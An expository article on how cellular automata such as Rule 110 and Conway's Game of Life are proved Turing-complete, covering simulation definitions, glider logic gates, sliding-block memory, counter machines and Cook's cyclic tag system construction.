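# Turing completeness of cellular automata and what it says about how a computation is carried out

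## Cellular automata, Turing machines and simulation

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states, that all change at once by the same rule. The rule determines a cell's next state from the present states of the cells near it. *Computation in Cellular Automata* (Mitchell, 1998) lists fluid flow, galaxy formation and earthquakes among the things scientists have modelled with such grids. Computer scientists have also studied them as computers. A few automata with very short rules can carry out every computation that a digital computer can, provided that someone chooses the right starting pattern and knows how to read the result. The best known are Rule 110 and John Conway's Game of Life. Such automata are called Turing-complete, after the Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. To prove that an automaton is Turing-complete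 is to show that it can simulate any Turing machine. What counts as simulation is not obvious, because an automaton has no place set aside for input or output.

### The grid and its rule

Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, define a cellular automaton by a finite set of states S, a neighbourhood and a local rule f. The neighbourhood is a fixed list of offsets n₁, …, n_k, which picks out the cells that count as near. The local rule turns the k states found there into one new state. A configuration c assigns a state to every cell of the grid, and the global rule F produces the next configuration by applying f everywhere:

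F(c)(v) = f(c(v + n₁), …, c(v + n_k)) for every cell v.

Every application of f uses the old configuration, so a cell's new state never affects a neighbour's update within the same step. Fⁿ means F applied n times.

A space-time diagram shows the successive configurations of a one-dimensional automaton, whose grid is a single row, printed one under another with time running down the page. Programs that draw these diagrams usually join the ends of the row into a ring. A ring of N two-state cells has only 2ᴺ configurations, so it must eventually repeat itself. Proofs of Turing completeness therefore use an infinite grid. In many of them, all but finitely many cells start in a quiescent state, which a cell keeps as long as its whole neighbourhood shares it.

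The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested the idea of a cellular automaton to John von Neumann, who wanted to know what logical organisation is sufficient for a machine to reproduce itself. Von Neumann had first imagined a machine floating on a lake among switches, girders, and cutting and welding parts, which it would pick up to build its copy. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) explains that the grid removed the mechanics but kept the logic. Von Neumann's automaton is two-dimensional, with 29 states per cell, and each cell's neighbourhood is itself and the four cells that share an edge with it. One state is blank. Sixteen belong to arrow-like elements that carry pulses in one of four directions, and four to junctions that combine, delay and branch pulses. The other eight are transient and occur only while a blank cell turns into a working element. Von Neumann used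 these elements to design wires, logic circuits, a memory tape and an arm that places new cells in empty territory. The finished machine can copy itself and perform any computation.

The rule table for von Neumann's 29-state cellular automaton has 29⁵ entries, which Smith (1976) puts at about 20 million in *Introduction to and Survey of Cellular Automata or Polyautomata Theory*. Von Neumann still considered 29 a small number of states, and he wanted the number to be small. Mitchell remarks that with a huge number of states per cell, one could build the high-level abilities directly into each cell, which would beg the question.

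### Rule 110 and the Game of Life

The smallest rules that are still interesting belong to the elementary cellular automata: one row, two states, and a neighbourhood made up of the cell and its two immediate neighbours. Three cells with two states each give eight possible neighbourhoods, and a rule chooses 0 or 1 for each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. Rule 110 is this one:

| Left (x) | Centre (y) | Right (z) | Next state of centre | Place value |
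|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 128 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 64 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number comes from a scheme Stephen Wolfram proposed in 1983. The outputs in the fourth column, read from top to bottom, form the binary number 01101110, and adding the place values beside the 1s gives 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 110. Anyone can therefore reconstruct the table from the number.

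The same rule can be written as a formula, in which the next state is (1 − xyz)·max(y, z). The factor max(y, z) is 1 whenever the centre cell y or the right cell z is 1, and the factor 1 − xyz makes the result 0 when all three cells are 1. Cook (2009) explains in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* that a 0 turns into a 1 if its right neighbour is 1, a 1 turns into a 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell stays as it is.

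Three steps from a single 1 on a background of 0s look like this:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |

In the first step, the cell to the left of the 1 has the neighbourhood 001 and turns on. The 1 has 010 and stays on, and the cell to its right has 100 and stays off. The second step adds another 1 on the left in the same way. In the third, the middle cell of the block 111 has 1s on both sides and turns off, leaving 1101. The next two steps give 11111 and 110001. The pattern grows only to the left, because 100 yields 0 and so the right-hand edge never advances.

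Conway invented the Game of Life in the 1960s. Its grid is two-dimensional, its cells are again 0 or 1 (dead or alive), and each cell's neighbourhood consists of the cell itself and the eight cells around it. A live cell stays alive if exactly two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. In all other cases the cell is dead at the next step. For example, in a horizontal bar of three live cells, the middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while the end cells have one each and die. The dead cells directly above and below the middle have three live neighbours each, so they come alive and the bar becomes vertical. One step later it is horizontal again. Other small patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, and Life's computing power depends on them.

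### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a head that scans one square at a time. All but a finite stretch of the tape starts out blank. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. For each pair of internal state and scanned symbol, a transition table gives the symbol to write, the next internal state and the direction in which to move the head. The machine stops when it reaches one particular internal state, called the halting state.

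A Turing machine that adds one to a binary number needs only one working state. The head starts on the last digit. If it scans a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it scans a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and halts. Given the tape 1011 (eleven), it produces 1010, then 1000, then 1100 (twelve).

Let x be the machine's full description at one moment, consisting of the tape contents, the head position and the internal state. Let T(x) be the description one step later, with T(x) = x if the machine has halted. Then Tⁿ(x) is the description after n steps.

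A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, given a tape that holds a coded description of that machine and its input. An automaton that simulates one universal machine can therefore indirectly simulate every Turing machine, and proofs that an automaton is universal usually work this way. Universal machines can be small; Marvin Minsky described one with six internal states and six symbols.

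Some machines never halt. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every machine and input, whether the machine will halt. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that takes a machine's description and uses the first program to check whether that machine halts when given its own description. The second program would loop forever if the answer is yes and halt if it is no. Given its own description, it would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction. The problem of determining whether a machine halts is called the halting problem, and every system that can simulate a universal machine inherits some form of it.

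### What it means to simulate

To compare an automaton with a Turing machine one needs two translations. An encoder E turns a machine description x into a configuration of the automaton, and a decoder D turns configurations back into machine descriptions. The automaton with global rule F simulates the machine T if

D(Fⁿ(E(x))) = Tⁿ(x) for every x and every n = 0, 1, 2, …

Encoding the machine's description, running the automaton for n steps and decoding the result gives the machine's description after n steps of its own. For n = 0, the equation means only that decoding undoes encoding. For larger n, every intermediate stage of the machine's computation must be recoverable, as well as the final answer. Cotler and colleagues adapt the equation from *Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024), which examines what it takes for a dynamical system to simulate a Turing machine. Both works restrict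 how much computing E and D may do, because a powerful enough encoder or decoder could carry out the whole computation itself.

The clearest example is a two-dimensional automaton published in 1971 by Alvy Ray Smith, who also wrote the 1976 survey. Mitchell describes it in detail. One row of the grid holds the tape, with one symbol per cell. In the row above, the cell directly over the scanned symbol holds the machine's internal state, and the other cells are quiescent. So E copies the tape into one row and puts the state above the scanned symbol, and D reads both back.

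A cell's neighbourhood has seven cells: itself, the ones to its left and right, the one above and the three below. Suppose the machine is in state v and scanning symbol u, and its rule is to write p, go into state q and move left. The tape cell containing u has v above it, and becomes p. The head cell, which contains v, becomes quiescent, as it does in every step. The cell to the left of the head has v beside it and u diagonally below, which together determine the move and the new state, so it becomes q. The cell to the right of the head also has v beside it and u diagonally below, but it stays quiescent because the move is to the left. These changes all happen in one update, so each step of the machine takes exactly one step of the automaton.

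Smith reduced the number of states by using the same ones as tape symbols in the lower row and as internal states in the upper. To simulate a machine with m symbols and n internal states, the automaton needs one more state per cell than the larger of m and n. Simulating Minsky's universal machine, which has six states and six symbols, therefore gives a universal automaton with seven states per cell.

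Often F needs several steps for each step of T. The definition of Cotler and colleagues allows for this with a delay function, which gives the number of automaton steps that correspond to the next machine step and may vary from one configuration to another. A small case with a constant delay comes from Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*. There the simulated system is Rule 110 itself rather than a Turing machine, but the equation has the same form. The encoder writes each 0 as the block 100 and each 1 as 000. The first cell of every block then becomes 1 only if both its neighbours differ from it. The second cell follows the same rule, and also becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 0. The third becomes 1 only if both its neighbours are 0. (Since cells in different positions follow different rules, this is an ordinary cellular automaton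 only if one counts each block as a single cell with eight states.) Encoding 0010, with further 0s on either side, and running three steps gives:

| Step | Blocks | Decoded row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 100 000 100 | 0 0 1 0 |
| 1 | 100 101 010 100 | none |
| 2 | 100 111 110 100 | none |
| 3 | 100 000 000 100 | 0 1 1 0 |

The last row is what Rule 110 produces from 0010 in one step. The two rows in between contain blocks such as 101 and 111, which encode neither 0 nor 1, so the decoder has no output for them.

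Automata that simulate Turing machines directly can use fewer states and neighbours than Smith's first design. Smith lists one-dimensional universal automata with 18 states and a three-cell neighbourhood, or two states and a 21-cell neighbourhood. *Universal Computation in Simple One-Dimensional Cellular Automata* (Lindgren and Nordahl, 1990) gives one with seven states and a three-cell neighbourhood. The 18-state rule has 5,832 table entries and the seven-state rule has 343, while Rule 110 has eight. Rule 110's smaller table requires a more complicated encoder. Smith's 1971 encoder copies a tape into a row, whereas Cook's encoder for Rule 110 has to convert the Turing machine into two other kinds of machine and then fill the infinite row on both sides with repeating patterns.

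### Halting and output

A Turing machine's answer is what is on its tape when it halts, but a cellular automaton keeps updating forever. Cotler and colleagues quote Nicolas Ollinger: "Cellular automata have no halting condition and no output." Someone outside the automaton therefore has to decide which event counts as halting, and which cells hold the answer and when.

A common way to tell that the simulated machine has halted is to wait for a particular word. Richard (2008), in *Rule 110*, calls an automaton Turing universal if, for any Turing machine, there is an easily computed way to turn inputs into starting rows and a fixed word that appears in the space-time diagram exactly when the machine halts on that input. In Cook's construction the word is 01101001101000. No program can determine, for every starting row that the construction produces, whether this word will ever appear, because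 such a program would solve the halting problem.

This criterion is much weaker than the simulation equation, which preserves the machine's whole history if one looks at the right moments. The criterion preserves only one yes-or-no fact about each computation.

### Functions and algorithms

A mathematical function pairs each input with an output. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output, and different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, one algorithm adds up the list 3, 1, 4, 2 by keeping a running total of 3, 4, 8 and 10. Another adds the pairs, 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 + 2 = 6, and then adds the results to get 10. Both use three additions on this list, and they give the same sum as each other on any list.

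The two methods differ internally. The running total passes through 8, a number that never occurs in the pairwise method, and changing that 8 to 0 before the last addition would make the result 2. The methods also differ in speed when several additions can happen at the same time. For 1,024 numbers, both take 1,023 additions, but the running total needs them one after another, while the pairwise method finishes in ten rounds. A system's internal organisation consists of its intermediate states and the way each brings about the next, and the function the system computes does not by itself determine that organisation.

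The simulation equation determines more than the function computed, since it requires the automaton to pass through states that decode to the successive stages of one particular machine. But it does not constrain what happens between the moments when the decoder applies, as in the two undecodable rows of Noronha's example, or how the automaton produces the stages that do decode.

Turing machines can also simulate cellular automata. Cook describes small ones, including one with two states and five symbols, that simulate Rule 110. They produce the same rows as Rule 110, but they visit the cells one at a time, while Rule 110 updates the whole row at once. The head sweeps back and forth over an ever wider stretch of tape, and each sweep to the right computes one more row. Because the stretch keeps widening, the number of moves grows as the square of the number of rows, the rate given in *Small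 weakly universal Turing machines* (2007).

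## How the Game of Life is proved Turing-complete

Smith's automaton works as a Turing machine because Smith wrote the machine's transition table into the local rule. The Game of Life's rule only counts live neighbours, so the starting pattern has to contain the whole computer. Conway showed how to build one in *Winning Ways for Your Mathematical Plays* (1982), which he wrote with Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy. In his design, small moving patterns carry signals, collisions between them act as logic gates, and the position of a single block of cells stores a number of any size.

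### Gliders, guns and eaters

The signals are gliders. A glider has five live cells and changes shape as it moves. Here is one in a window of four by four cells:

| Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 0010 | 1010 | 0010 | 0100 | 0010 |
| 1110 | 0110 | 1010 | 0011 | 0001 |
| 0000 | 0100 | 0110 | 0110 | 0111 |

The first shape returns at step 4, one cell further down and one further right. A glider therefore moves one cell diagonally every four steps until it hits something.

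Conway had asked whether the number of live cells in a Life pattern could grow without limit. Bill Gosper won a $50 prize in 1970 by finding a pattern that stays in place and emits a glider every 30 steps, now known as Gosper's gun. Rendell (2014), in *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life*, explains that the gun consists of two "queen bee shuttles" back to back. Each shuttle moves to and fro and leaves a small still pattern behind whenever it turns, and the debris from these patterns produces one glider per cycle.

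Builders remove unwanted gliders with an eater, a small stationary pattern that destroys a glider on contact and then recovers its own shape. Two gliders that meet at right angles with the right timing also destroy each other, leaving no live cells. With other timings, the collision can leave a stationary block or turn one glider back the way it came (a kickback). Even a clean collision takes a few steps to clear, as Rennard notes in *Implementation of logical functions in the Game of Life*, so successive gliders must be far enough apart, as those from Gosper's gun are.

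### Gates

A stream from a gun has a slot for one glider every 30 steps. A glider in a slot stands for 1 and an empty slot for 0, so the stream carries a sequence of bits.

Suppose the input is A = 1101, with the leftmost bit arriving first. In a NOT gate, a gun fires an unbroken stream of gliders across A's path at right angles, and each of them reaches the crossing together with one slot of A. The first, second and fourth slots of A contain gliders, which collide with the gliders from the gun, and both gliders in each pair vanish. The third slot is empty, so the third glider from the gun passes through. The gun's stream is therefore 0010 beyond the crossing, which is NOT A. The output travels in the gun's direction, so the gate also turns the signal through a right angle.

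In an AND gate, the gun's stream crosses two parallel inputs, first B and then A. Let B = 1011. The first crossing leaves 0100 in the gun's stream, which is NOT B. A runs slightly later than B, so that each slot of A meets the gun slot that has already met the corresponding bit of B. What remains of A is the output:

| Slot | A | B | Where the gun's stream crosses B | Where it crosses A | Output |
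|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | both gliders vanish | A's glider passes | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | the gun's glider passes | both gliders vanish | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | both gliders vanish | no glider arrives | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | both gliders vanish | A's glider passes | 1 |

The output 1001 has a 1 exactly where both inputs do. If both bits in a slot were 0, the gun's glider would survive both crossings and run into an eater on the far side. In an OR gate, the first gun's stream crosses both inputs and keeps a glider only where both are 0, so the gate needs a second gun to invert the result.

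Myreen and Carneiro (2025), in *GOL in GOL in HOL*, reduce the logic to one operation. When stream b crosses stream a, what remains of a is "a and not b". Since a gun supplies a constant 1, NOT a is "1 and not a", and a AND b is "a and not (1 and not b)". Their own gates use the lightweight spaceship, a moving pattern larger than a glider that travels horizontally or vertically.

Myreen and Carneiro simulated each gate with variables in place of the incoming bits, because testing a few inputs would not show that the gate works on all of them. After 60 steps the pattern was the same as before, except that every variable had moved one slot further through the gate. The gate therefore keeps working for as long as inputs arrive, whatever they are. Myreen and Carneiro did this check in HOL4, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof.

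### Circuits of any size

AND and NOT are enough to express any function from a fixed number of input bits to a fixed number of output bits. Connecting many gates also requires moving, crossing, copying and delaying signals.

Sending a signal takes no hardware, because gliders travel through empty space. Crossing two streams is harder. They collide if each has a glider every 30 steps, but with a glider every 60 steps, each stream can pass through the gaps in the other. Conway used kickbacks to thin the streams. To copy a signal, he let only one glider in ten carry information and used the other positions in the stream to make the copies. A signal can be delayed by sending it along a longer path. A stream that runs around a closed loop keeps its bits indefinitely, so it can serve as memory.

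In the mid-1980s David Buckingham and Mark Niemiec built a circuit of this kind that adds two binary numbers. Each number arrives as a stream with one digit every 60 steps, lowest digit first. In Rendell's example the inputs are 0111 and 1100, which in this order mean 14 and 3, and after 900 steps the adder has produced 10001, which is 17. It can add numbers of any length because it only has to store the carry from one digit to the next.

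Gates can be joined safely if they do not disturb each other. Myreen and Carneiro proved that two patterns evolve independently during a step if no cell is in or next to both. They also proved that two working circuits form a larger working circuit if their areas do not overlap and every output on the shared border meets a matching input. One can apply the second theorem repeatedly.

Timing is still a problem because Myreen and Carneiro's AND gate delays one input by 300 steps and the other by 360. In a large circuit, copies of the same signal therefore arrive at different moments, and the output is wrong for a while. They solve this with a slow clock signal that updates the stored bit only after the rest of the circuit has settled. The circuit they verified this way is 3,150 cells on a side and computes the next state of a single Life cell, so a grid of copies, itself a Life pattern, simulates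 the Game of Life.

### A block as unlimited memory

A finite circuit has finite memory, while a Turing machine's tape is unlimited. A loop with n slots can hold only 2ⁿ different contents, and however many loops a builder includes, some computation will need more. An infinite row of loops would remove the limit but make the starting pattern infinite. Conway found a way to use the empty part of the grid instead.

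The device is called a sliding-block memory. A block is a square of four live cells, and it never changes on its own, because each of them has three live neighbours. Its distance from a home position, measured along a diagonal, represents a number. To change the number, the circuit fires a group of gliders that shifts the block. According to the Life Lexicon, a glossary reproduced on Edwin Martin's site *Conway's Game of Life*, Conway's original version uses two gliders to pull the block three cells inwards and thirty to push it three cells outwards, with three cells representing one unit. In 1990 Dean Hickerson built a working sliding-block memory with one cell per unit, which uses two gliders to subtract 1 and three to add 1.

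The circuit must also detect whether the number is zero. Conway's design checks whether the block is in its home position. Hickerson's design sends an extra glider across the pattern with every subtraction, and that glider disappears only if the block has just reached zero. In both designs, the circuit stays the same size however large the number becomes.

### Why counters are enough

Minsky showed in 1967 that a finite program with a few such counters can do whatever a Turing machine can. His machines are known as register machines or counter machines. They need only three kinds of instruction: add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter or jump elsewhere in the program if it is already zero, and halt. The following program adds the contents of counter c₁ to counter c₂:

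| Label | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | If c₁ is 0, go to 3. Otherwise subtract 1 from c₁ and go to 2. |
| 2 | Add 1 to c₂ and go to 1. |
| 3 | Halt. |

Starting with c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 3, it runs the loop twice and halts with c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 5.

In a simulation of a Turing machine with the symbols 0 and 1, one counter holds the part of the tape to the left of the head and another holds the part to the right. Each part is a binary number whose lowest digit is the one nearest the head. If the tape is 1011 and the head is on the third digit, the left part is binary 10, which is 2, and the right part is 1. When the machine writes 0 and moves left, the new 0 joins the right part, which doubles from 1 to 2. The left part halves from 2 to 1, and the remainder, 0, is the symbol now under the head. The tape is now 1001, with the head on the second digit.

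Doubling and halving take only the basic instructions and a spare counter. To halve a number, the program repeatedly subtracts 2 from its counter and adds 1 to the spare one. With n symbols on one side of the head, the number can be as large as 2ⁿ − 1, so the instructions needed to move the head once can grow exponentially with the length of the tape.

Speed does not matter for the proof. The program is a finite list of instructions, so a finite circuit of guns and gates can carry it out. Each counter adds one block and the equipment to move it. The starting pattern is therefore finite, and the memory grows as the blocks move away into empty space.

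Conway and his co-authors also proposed that the computer could signal a result by destroying itself at the end of a calculation, leaving the grid empty. A general procedure for predicting whether any given Life pattern will die out would then solve the halting problem, so, as Mitchell points out, no such procedure can exist.

### Machines that people have built

*Winning Ways* described the parts and argued that they could be combined, but did not present a complete machine. Paul Chapman built one in 2002, using Hickerson's memory. It has 12 counters, 87 instructions and 240,000 live cells, and it can simulate any other counter machine. The user enters the program to be simulated as a few large numbers, each of which encodes a list as the exponents of successive primes. For example, the list 3, 2 becomes 2³ × 3² = 72. The machine takes about 32.5 million Life steps to compute 1 + 1.

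Rendell wanted a proof that people could follow by watching it, with input and output that were easy to read, so he built a Turing machine directly, completing it in 2000. The machine has three internal states and three symbols. Its transition table is an array of memory loops, with a row for each state and a column for each symbol. In every cycle, one spaceship flies along the row for the current state and another along the column for the scanned symbol. They collide beside the loop where the row and column meet, and the collision opens a gate that lets the loop's contents out. Four of each loop's eight slots hold the next state, three hold the symbol to write, and one holds the direction of the move.

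The tape consists of two stacks of cells, one for each side of the head. To move the tape past the head, the machine pushes a symbol onto one stack and pops one from the other. A stack cell holds its symbol as gliders trapped between two glider streams, which kick them back and forth. Gaps in the streams let the gliders out.

Rendell's first machine doubles a row of 1s. Given 11, it produces 1111 in 15 cycles of 11,040 Life steps each. The delay in the simulation equation is therefore constant, and the decoder only has to translate groups of gliders into symbols. By contrast, a counter machine that simulates a Turing machine takes a varying amount of time for each of the Turing machine's steps, and the decoder has to convert numbers back into a tape.

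In 2010 Rendell enlarged the design to 13 states and eight symbols, which was enough for a universal Turing machine. The universal machine took 6,113 cycles, or nearly 116 million Life steps, to simulate a small machine that doubles a string of three symbols. A laptop ran those steps in less than two minutes.

But the stacks in both machines had a fixed length, and a universal machine needs an unlimited tape. *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes how Rendell removed this restriction in 2011 by having the pattern build its own tape. Two convoys of "rakes", moving patterns that emit gliders at regular intervals, travel along either side of each stack. Their gliders meet at the end of the stack and assemble a new cell as a group of stationary patterns, which further gliders then set in motion. The convoys add blank cells faster than the machine can use them. Simulating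 the same string doubler on this version takes longer, 141 million steps.

LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, a short history of these machines, distinguishes those that can start from a finite pattern from those that need an infinite one:

| Machine | Memory | Initial size in cells | Life steps per machine cycle | Start needed for unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conway's design, 1982 | sliding blocks | not built | not built | finite |
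| Rendell's Turing machine, 2000 | fixed stacks | 1,700 × 1,600 | 11,040 | infinite |
| Chapman's counter machine, 2002 | sliding blocks | 3,800 × 18,860 | about 21,000 | finite |
| Rendell's universal machine, 2010 | fixed stacks | 12,690 × 12,652 | 18,960 | infinite |
| Rendell's universal machine, 2011 | growing stacks | larger, because of the convoys | about 23,000 | finite |

The two machines do different amounts of work per cycle. Chapman's changes only one counter, while Rendell's carries out a full Turing machine step.

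### What the builder supplies

In Rendell's Turing machines, the transition table consists of gliders going round in loops. Rendell programs a loop by deleting some of its gliders, and deleting different ones gives a different Turing machine under the same Game of Life rule. The rule itself contains no counters, stacks or transition tables. People have also built computers with a more familiar layout in the Game of Life. LifeWiki lists an 8-bit programmable computer that Nicolas Loizeau made in 2016 and a 32-bit processor with 15 registers from December 2024.

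These designs took decades of work. In *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century of the Game of Life*, Wolfram treats the collected patterns as data on how engineers innovate. The proof of Turing completeness depends on this kind of design work because it shows that suitable starting patterns exist by explaining how to construct them. It gives no reason to expect that a randomly chosen pattern will work as a computer.

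The rule applies equally to patterns that nobody designed. Rennard describes one called the R-pentomino, which starts with only five live cells. It changes unpredictably for 1,103 steps, then settles into scattered small patterns that either stay still or blink, while six gliders move away.

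## How Rule 110 is proved Turing-complete

Rule 110's grid is a single row, so a signal can't go around an obstacle as it can in the Game of Life. It must pass through every pattern in its way without damaging it. Cook therefore chose to simulate a cyclic tag system, a machine that needs very few connections between its parts. It stores a string of bits, removes bits at one end and adds new ones at the other. In the proof, a tag system simulates a Turing machine, a cyclic tag system simulates the tag system, and Rule 110 simulates the cyclic tag system.

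Wolfram suspected by 1985 that Rule 110 was universal. According to Wolfram Science's *History [of universality in 1D cellular automata]*, he set out to prove this in 1991, while writing *A New Kind of Science*, and left the details to a young assistant, Matthew Cook. After a few months Cook doubted that a proof would ever be found, but Wolfram insisted that he continue. Cook wrote a design program for arranging Rule 110's moving patterns and had the main elements of a proof in 1994. He explained it at a Santa Fe Institute conference in 1998. The Esolangs wiki's *Rule 110* lists a lawsuit, Wolfram Research Inc. v. Cook, filed in 2000 in the Central District of California. Wolfram's book included a sketch of the proof when it came out in 2002, and Cook published his own paper, *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, in 2004. Wolfram says that some mistakes were corrected in 1998, but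 Cook replies that the construction was complete in 1994 and that in 1998 he only chose a compact arrangement for a program that generates starting rows.

### Tag systems

A 2-tag system has a finite alphabet and a word for each symbol. At every step it deletes the first two symbols of a string and appends the word for the first one. It halts when fewer than two symbols remain. Wolfram Cloud's *Cross-Validation*, a notebook of test cases, uses the rules 0 → 10 and 1 → 0. Starting from 0011, this system deletes 00 and appends 10 to get 1110, then produces 100, 00, 10 and 0, and halts.

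Emil Post, who introduced tag systems, wondered whether their behaviour might be impossible to predict in general. Minsky confirmed this by showing that tag systems that delete six symbols per step can simulate any Turing machine (Neary, 2008, *Small universal Turing machines*). John Cocke and Minsky later reduced the number of symbols deleted per step to two.

As with the counter machines in the Game of Life, two numbers represent the tape, and moving the head doubles one and halves the other. A tag system stores a number in unary, as a run of identical symbols, so 6 is aaaaaa. With the rule a → b, each step deletes two a's and appends one b, so the run becomes bbb. With the rule a → bbbb, the run becomes twelve b's. One pass through the string can therefore halve one number and double the other.

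The remainder, which gives the symbol now under the head, affects where the next step starts. Suppose the symbols c and d follow the run. If the run is aaaa, two steps delete it exactly, and the next step starts at c. If the run is aaa, the second step deletes the last a and c, and the next step starts at d. The system can append different words for c and d, so what it appends from then on depends on whether the number was even or odd. Every symbol also includes the Turing machine's internal state, so the alphabet contains a separate version of a, b and the rest for each state. Richard works out a variant that deletes four symbols at a time and takes three passes through the string for each step of the Turing machine.

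### Cyclic tag systems

With gliders, it would be hard to build a device that recognises a symbol from a large alphabet and looks up its word. Cook invented cyclic tag systems to make the lookup unnecessary. A cyclic tag system works on bits and has a fixed list of words, which it goes through in order, starting again after the last. At each step it deletes the first bit of the string. If that bit was 1, it appends the current word, and if it was 0, it appends nothing. In both cases it moves on to the next word in the list. Here is the system with the list (11, 0) and the starting string 10:

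| Step | String | Current word | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | deletes 1, appends 11 |
| 1 | 011 | 0 | deletes 0, appends nothing |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | deletes 1, appends 11 |
| 3 | 111 | 0 | deletes 1, appends 0 |
| 4 | 110 | 11 | deletes 1, appends 11 |

To simulate a 2-tag system with k symbols, a cyclic tag system encodes the i-th symbol as k bits, all 0 except for a 1 in position i. Its list has 2k words. The first k are the encoded words that the 2-tag system appends for each symbol, in order, and the other k are empty. As the cyclic tag system deletes the k bits of the first symbol, it goes through the first k words in the list and reaches the single 1 at the word for that symbol, so it appends only that word. It then deletes the next symbol's bits while going through the empty words, so that symbol adds nothing.

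In the notebook's example, 0 becomes 10 and 1 becomes 01, and the list is 0110, 10 and two empty words. The tag string 0011 becomes 10100101:

| Step | String | Current word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10100101 | 0110 |
| 1 | 01001010110 | 10 |
| 2 | 1001010110 | empty |
| 3 | 001010110 | empty |
| 4 | 01010110 | 0110 |

The last string decodes to 1110, which is what the 2-tag system produces from 0011 in one step.

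*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* gives explicit instructions for compiling any Turing machine and its tape into a starting row for Rule 110. The lists for universal machines are long. For Minsky's universal machine with six states and six symbols, Cook's formulas give a tag system with 168 symbols that deletes eight at a time. The cyclic tag system's list then has 8 × 168 = 1,344 words, at least 1,176 of them empty.

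### The background and its gliders

Gliders in the Game of Life travel through empty space. In Rule 110 they travel through a repeating background, which Cook calls the ether. One row of it consists of these 14 cells, over and over:

11111000100110

Applying Rule 110 to this row gives

10001001101111

The background in Rule 110 is a repeating sequence of 14 cells. Each step shifts this sequence four cells to the left. After seven steps it has moved 28 cells, which is twice its width, so the background repeats every seven steps.

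A glider in Rule 110 is a local irregularity in this background that recovers its shape after a fixed number of steps. Martínez, McIntosh and colleagues, in *Reproducing the cyclic tag system developed by Matthew Cook with Rule 110*, tabulate the speeds and periods of the known ones. Cook's starting rows need only three basic kinds:

| Glider | Motion | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A | two cells right every 3 steps | clock signals, in packets of four |
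| C₂ | none; repeats every 7 steps | stored bits |
| Ē | eight cells left every 30 steps | the word list, and new bits on their way to storage |

### One step of the simulation

The string is in the middle of the row, with its first bit on the right. Each bit is a group of four stationary C₂ gliders, and their spacing determines whether the bit is a 1 or a 0. The word list approaches from the right. Each word begins with a cluster of gliders called a leader, followed by the word's bits. The clock signals approach from the left. Cook calls them ossifiers because they turn moving bits into stationary ones.

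A step of the cyclic tag system then goes as follows:

1. A leader hits the rightmost stored bit and destroys it. If the bit was a 1, the collision produces a signal called an acceptor. If it was a 0, it produces a rejector.
2. The bits of the word, arriving behind the leader, run into this signal. An acceptor converts each of them into a form that can pass through stored bits. A rejector deletes them.
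3. The next word's leader absorbs the acceptor or rejector. This collision also changes the leader into the form in which it can destroy the next stored bit.
4. The accepted bits travel left through the rest of the string and leave it intact.
5. Beyond the end of the string they meet the ossifiers. Each packet of four A gliders replaces one Ē with one C₂, and four of these make up a new stored bit.

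In the earlier example, with the list (11, 0) and the string 10, the stored bits are 01 from left to right, since the first bit is on the right. The leader of the word 11 destroys the 1, and the resulting acceptor lets both bits of the word through. They cross the remaining 0 and stop on its left. The row is now 110, which represents the string 011 when read from right to left. The next leader destroys the 0, and the resulting rejector deletes the word 0 that follows, leaving 11.

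The next leader can arrive while accepted bits are still moving. So when Cotler and colleagues worked out how to read the string from the row at each step, they counted the moving bits as part of the string.

A cyclic tag system compiled from a Turing machine stops appending words once the machine has halted. No moving bits are then left to use up the ossifiers, so one eventually hits a stored bit. The collision produces a different kind of glider, called F, which appears only if the machine halts. The sequence of cell states that signals halting in Cook's construction first occurs in this collision.

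### Why spacing and phase must be exact

The same two gliders can collide in several ways, depending on how they are aligned. When an Ē meets a C₂, the outcome depends only on the distance between them modulo 4, measured in columns of the triangles that make up the background. The gliders cross and continue in just one of the four alignments. When an Ē meets a packet of A gliders, the outcome depends on the distance modulo 6, measured along a diagonal. One alignment lets the Ē pass. Three others leave a C₂ behind, but only one of those fits the rest of the construction.

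Some parts of the machine differ only in alignment. For example, when a leader destroys a stored bit, two unwanted Ē gliders travel left along with any accepted bits. The accepted bits are also Ē gliders, and ossifiers must stop them but let the unwanted ones pass.

This requirement means that the length of every word in the list must be a multiple of six. Cook adds up the distances and finds that after a rejector deletes a word of c bits, the next pair of unwanted gliders starts from an offset of 10c + 2, modulo 6. This offset must be 2 for the gliders to pass the ossifiers, so c must be a multiple of 3. The next leader reaches its stored bit at an offset of 6c + 1, modulo 4. This offset must be 1, so c must also be even.

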